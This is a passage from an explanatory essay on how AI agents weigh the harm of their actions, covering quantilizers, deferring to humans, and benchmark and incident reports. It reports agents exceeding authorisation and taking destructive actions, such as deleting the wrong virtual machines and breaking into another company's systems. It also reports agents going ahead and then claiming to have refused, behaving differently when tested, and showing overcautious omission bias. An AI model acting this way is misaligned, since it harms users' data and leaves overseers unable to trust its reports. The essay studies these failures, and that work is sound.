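The bound applies to each choice separately, so it weakens quickly over a series of choices. An agent that picks each of three steps from the top 10% could make a particular harmful sequence a thousand times as likely. To keep the factor at ten, the agent has to rank and sample whole plans, but records of how technicians carry out whole plans are harder to obtain. The agent also can't rely on finding plans much better than what technicians do, since such plans hardly appear in the record.

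A quantilizer can also go wrong if the trusted people know something it doesn't. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 84% of unreferenced folders are junk and 16% matter, and a technician opens each folder and deletes only the junk. Her record is an 84% deletion rate with no losses. An agent that deletes 84% of such folders without opening them destroys something that matters in about 13% of cases, even if it doesn't try to do better than she does. The trusted distribution therefore has to be safe for an agent that has only this agent's information.

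### When is it worth asking?

An agent that defers to the woman can use what she knows about the folder. In the example of the three theories, deleting the folder without asking has an expected value of 0.38. Asking first has an expected value of 0.938 if she knows whether the folder matters and always answers correctly, because the agent then deletes it only when that is harmless.

If the woman gives the wrong answer with probability ε, however, the value of asking falls to 0.938 − 1.496ε, so asking is better than deleting only if ε is below about 37%. If the agent is certain that deletion is harmless, deleting is worth 1 and asking is worth 1 − ε, so even a slight chance of a mistake is a reason not to ask. An agent whose model leaves out the harm is in this position, and will see her answer only as a possible source of error.

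*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives general results of this kind. In its model, a robot learns what a person wants from her choices, and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. If she is fully rational, the robot always has reason to stay under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A system that produces a single best guess doesn't meet this condition. In the folder example, representing the uncertainty isn't enough if she makes too many mistakes.

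She may also seem to make more mistakes than she does. Suppose the agent asks her whether she would rather keep an old photo album or have room for a new video project, and she can't rank them. If she has to pick one, she may choose the album on Monday and the project on Friday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look less than fully rational to a robot. An agent that mistook her reversals for a 40% error rate would stop asking her about the folder. Developers often train language models on forced choices between two answers, so this problem could be common. The remedy is to let people say they can't compare the options, and to let the agent represent such incomplete preferences.

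The paper also proposes that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the agent's task, so that no amount of freed disk space could outweigh it. Such an agent would shut down if the woman told it to, even if it saw no danger. But it might not ask her before deleting the folder, so the photographs could be gone before she told it to stop.

### Asking because a situation is unfamiliar

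An agent can avoid that weakness by asking a mentor for help whenever it is in an unfamiliar situation, whether or not it expects harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns when to ask. The paper counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe and aims to keep the agent's total chance of causing one almost as low as the mentor's. This standard is demanding because an agent that avoids catastrophe with 99.9% probability at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

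They first prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one for certain. But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn from examples, an agent can make both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows.

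Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards. They begin with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying the actions can't tell which is which before choosing, and neither optimism nor pessimism helps it, but a mentor who knows can show it which action to take.

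Their agent learns a rule for predicting the mentor's choices and uses it to propose an action. It then searches the unfamiliar situations in which it has asked for help and finds the one most like the present where the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's choice, and remembers it. A disk-space agent of this kind would delete a browser cache if the woman had already told it to delete a very similar one, but it would ask about any folder unlike those it had asked about before.

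The method assumes that an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, it assumes that copying the mentor's choice from another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant, *L*, times the distance between the two situations. The agent doesn't need to know *L*.

It doesn't need a hypothesis about the harm either. The agent never observes how dangerous its actions were, so its behaviour can't depend on that. Plaut and colleagues point out that their bounds on catastrophe hold for every pattern of danger that fits the similarity assumption, whether the harm is lost photographs or something nobody has imagined. They use the same fact to prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, because the harms covered by the bounds include ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have.

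In practice, the agent would have to ask very often. If *n* features describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is 3% of steps with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. They expect that an initial set of examples could reduce it considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

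The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem in machine learning. If the disk-space agent compares folders only by size, age and links to programs, a folder of photographs may look identical to a cache the woman has already told it to delete. The similarity assumption then fails, and the agent deletes the photographs without asking. The agent has to notice the features that distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, but it doesn't have to identify the harm, which is often harder. For example, it can notice that a folder is full of a file type it has never deleted before, even if it doesn't know why anyone would want those files.

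Asking also limits harm only as far as the person asked is careful and well informed. If the woman says yes without looking, the agent learns to delete similar folders. If the folder holds the script that a colleague runs once a year, she may not know about it either. In that case, moving the folder to an external drive for a year would protect the script even though a careful question to her would not.

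## How well do today's AI agents judge the harm of their own actions?

Most of the rules for limiting harm work only if the agent stops or asks when it has reason to. Tests suggest that today's agents, mostly language models connected to tools, too often continue when they should stop or ask.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 of each of three kinds:

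- **Missing context.** The instruction is harmless, but something the agent comes across makes it harmful. For example, the user asks it to post a file's contents as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- **Ambiguity.** The user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder. There are two scripts, and agents often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted every file.
- **Contradictory or impossible goals.** The user asks the agent to protect confidential files by letting everyone read and change them.

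A separate language model judged whether each agent meant to pursue the goal regardless, and whether it managed to. On a sample of runs, the model agreed with human judges 94% of the time.

| Model | Missing context | Ambiguity | Contradictory goals | All tasks | All tasks, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 90% | 97% | 96% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 97% | 77% | 93% | 89% | 18% |
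| o4-mini | 90% | 77% | 93% | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 87% | 97% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 80% | 80% | 84% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 77% | 93% | 84% | 21% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 77% | 60% | 83% | 73% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 63% | 80% | 66% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 57% | 70% | 63% | 39% |

The first four columns of figures show how often the agent meant to go ahead. The average across the nine models was 81%. The two small models, Llama and Qwen, did the least damage only because they usually failed at what they tried to do.

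The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the 81% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. All nine models are also more than a year old. When the researchers told the agents to consider safety and context, and to pause and reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63% to 21% and GPT-4.1's from 84% to 44%. Other models improved less, and Qwen got slightly worse. So at least two of the models could recognise many of these problems but didn't look for them unless told to.

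All 90 tasks had something wrong with them, so an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks to avoid this problem. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail that makes going ahead a mistake, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that chose at random could get both right in at most 25% of pairs.

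Across 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks, agents were right on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high, and was the only model that did better on the tasks it should have declined than on those it should have carried out.

Some of these failures were harmless. In runs where agents should have held back, they did so and explained why 60% of the time. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user there was a problem. They simply went ahead in 20%, and in the remaining 3% they usually went ahead and then claimed to have refused.

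About half of the tasks required the agent to change something, such as deleting a file or sending money, and the rest only asked for a report. Agents correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that required a change and 61.8% of those that asked for a report. An agent that was weighing harm would probably have held back more readily when the task required a change.

### The newest measurements

An agent can also overstep without doing damage, for instance by deleting junk emails when the user only asked which ones to delete. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things the user hasn't authorised. They turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks and gave them to four recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual models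 ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that users can expect an agent to overstep in one of every five tasks they delegate. That estimate is probably too high for everyday work, since every task in the test was based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped. But models released in 2026 still overstepped in the test, and thinking for longer didn't solve the problem. The rate was 19.3% with little reasoning and 19.1% with a lot.

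The agents could ask a simulated user for guidance, and did so before finishing in 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. This fits the case for deferral, but it doesn't show that asking caused the difference, because agents may ask more often when they are already being careful. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy person might have approved some.

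Developers run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

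OpenAI also built a test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Tenten (2026) reports a third result from OpenAI, that the rate of unintended behaviour in computer use fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra.

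Anthropic's models improved similarly on a test of destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the company's findings, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

These are large improvements, but the developers designed the tests and ran them on their own models. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Small samples are another limitation. After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. If failures are independent, even a 0.8% rate means a 55% chance of at least one destructive action in 100 situations like those in Anthropic's test.

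### Harm the agent had not considered

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave in a live laboratory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to one agent, Ash, which ran on the language model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris.

Another researcher, Natalie, told Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep it secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She agreed, and Ash checked with her once more before doing it. Ash lost access to its email, and Chris had to set everything up again, but the email with the password was still in the mailbox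 on the provider's website.

Ash therefore misjudged both the benefit and the harm of the reset. It expected the secret to be gone, but the reset affected only Ash's own machine. It also did not foresee the harm to Chris, whose assistant no longer had working email. Ash asked Natalie before acting, but she had nothing to lose from the reset. Ash could also have suggested that she change her password.

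Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, a classic difficulty in AI. A program must account for what an action will change and what it will leave unchanged, but nobody can list every such fact in advance. The comparison fits Ash's failure to connect the email setup with its owner. It fits less well with the word "nuclear", which suggests that Ash recognized the step was drastic but not who would suffer from it.

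The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for examples, not measuring a rate. But they found this one through ordinary persistence, without any technical attack on the agent.

A second case comes from OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, recounts it from the system card. A user asked the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 (simulated computers on a shared server). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might have been lost.

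The model treated permission to delete three specific machines as permission to delete any three. The user's request was good evidence that machines 1 to 3 were disposable, but not that the others were. Somebody had set up those other machines and not asked for their removal, which is a reason to think they were still useful.

Users have reported similar losses outside the laboratory. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, records that several developers lost files and entire databases. An AI wrote the entry's summary from press coverage, so it is much weaker evidence about what the model had considered.

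### Looking ahead before acting

To avoid such mistakes, an agent needs what *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) calls a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to, including its indirect effects. In the paper's example, an agent writes and runs a database migration, a change to how a database is organised. The command may look harmless, but the damage appears one or two steps later. According to the paper, agents built on language models mostly lack a forward model.

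*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to predict what an agent will observe after its next action in seven kinds of environment. For example, such a model has to predict the error message a script will produce, or the screen that will appear after a tap on a phone.

This helps catch commands that fail immediately. It may not help much with the folder, because a model that learned from the immediate results of commands may have had no examples of losses discovered only months later.

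Predictions help only if agents use them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a simulator to consult before acting. Many tended not to use it, even when it would have improved their foresight, and larger or more capable models tended to use it less. An agent that is confident in its plan is less likely to check it, which is a problem if that confidence comes from an incomplete model of the world.

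Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that current agents are built to treat ignorance as uncertainty about things they already represent, so a consideration missing from an agent's model doesn't make the agent any less confident. Their claim rests on argument rather than measurement, but it explains why asking an agent how sure it is may give no warning that it has missed something.

Adding knowledge of causes to the forward model is hard, though it seems an obvious remedy. *Outcome-Aware Agents* withdraws a result from its first version because that version's causal model had learned no causal links in any run.

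### Harm the agent saw and went ahead with

In other cases, the agent identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Shayegani and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked o4-mini to open a folder's permissions to everyone. It wrote that this was insecure and recommended a safer setting, then typed the insecure command. In another run, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4 to set aside 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk. It described the request as unsafe and unrealistic, but carried on because the user had asked for it.

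Liu and colleagues found something similar in tasks where the problem became apparent only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had shown the agent the problem before it went ahead. The information was therefore available in those cases, though the agent may not have understood it.

A false accusation can have the same effect. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents by telling them they got a task wrong after they have completed it correctly. Some then damage the correct work, sometimes even after recognising the evidence that it was correct. They damage work they have just completed more often than work backed by saved evidence.

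In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings suggests that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. But knowing that an action is transgressive is different from knowing how much harm it will do, so this isn't quite evidence that the model foresaw the damage.

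Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that harm generally has little effect on whether agents take unauthorised actions. They wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy in one task but not the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such damage and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action would cause harm.

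Better forecasts would have helped Ash and the agent that deleted the wrong machines, but they would have helped o4-mini little because its forecast was already correct. Its problem is closer to deciding how much an expected harm should count against finishing the task, which Richens and colleagues' λ addresses.

### Too timid in conversation, too bold at work

Some evidence seems to suggest the opposite. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to language models. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did: they more often favoured doing nothing over an action with better results. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. A model with that bias might answer "no" both when the woman asks "Should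 I delete the folder?" and when she asks "Should I keep it?"

GPT-4o, one of the models in that study, was the weakest of the 17 in Liu and colleagues' test of agents. In pairs where it carried out the first task correctly, it held back on the second only 41% of the time. So a model can favour inaction when it gives advice and still act too readily when it has tools.

The most likely explanation is that "doing nothing" means something different in the two settings. In a dilemma, the model is an adviser with no task to finish, and "don't" looks like a safe answer. Once a user has given an agent a job, the agent is expected to finish it, and stopping needs a justification. This explanation doesn't require the models to hold a consistent view about harm. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases they found to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, and training on completed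 tasks could plausibly produce the opposite habit in agents.

The agents in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory showed both habits. They rarely took the initiative and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Yet one of them, Ash, destroyed its email setup when a stranger kept asking for help. Making a model more cautious in every situation therefore can't correct these biases, because it could make the model even less useful as an adviser without stopping it from deleting the wrong machine.

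### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Neither contains a prior over unknown effects, but each implies something about those effects.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to take special care with potentially destructive actions. It says that stopping for a person's approval is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic also asks Claude to be humble about what it can't see, to respect what it has inherited and can't replace, and not to break or remake things casually.

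This is close to the argument from an arranged world. It makes sense if the unforeseen effects of destroying something are harmful on average. But the constitution also says that waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as making its choices easy to reverse. With the full disk, that would mean moving the folder to an external drive and asking the woman about it later.

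OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on misunderstanding. It instructs the model to stay within the scope the user has agreed to, control side effects, and be especially careful about mistakes that can't be undone. This advice works even if unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, provided that the agent can still get a missed benefit later but can't undo a harm such as deleting a file.

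The weakness of this approach is that the agent has to suspect a misunderstanding. The woman may have meant exactly what she said about freeing some space but not known that the folder held her photographs, in which case an agent that checks only whether it has understood her will find nothing wrong.

A trained model can also depart from its developer's written rules. According to Hyrax, OpenAI's system card traced GPT-5.6's misbehaviour in coding partly to the model "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". An agent that assumes this gives no weight to effects nobody has mentioned, which in practice amounts to assuming that they average zero. The Model Spec calls for more caution, so the symmetric assumption seems to have come from training rather than the written rules.
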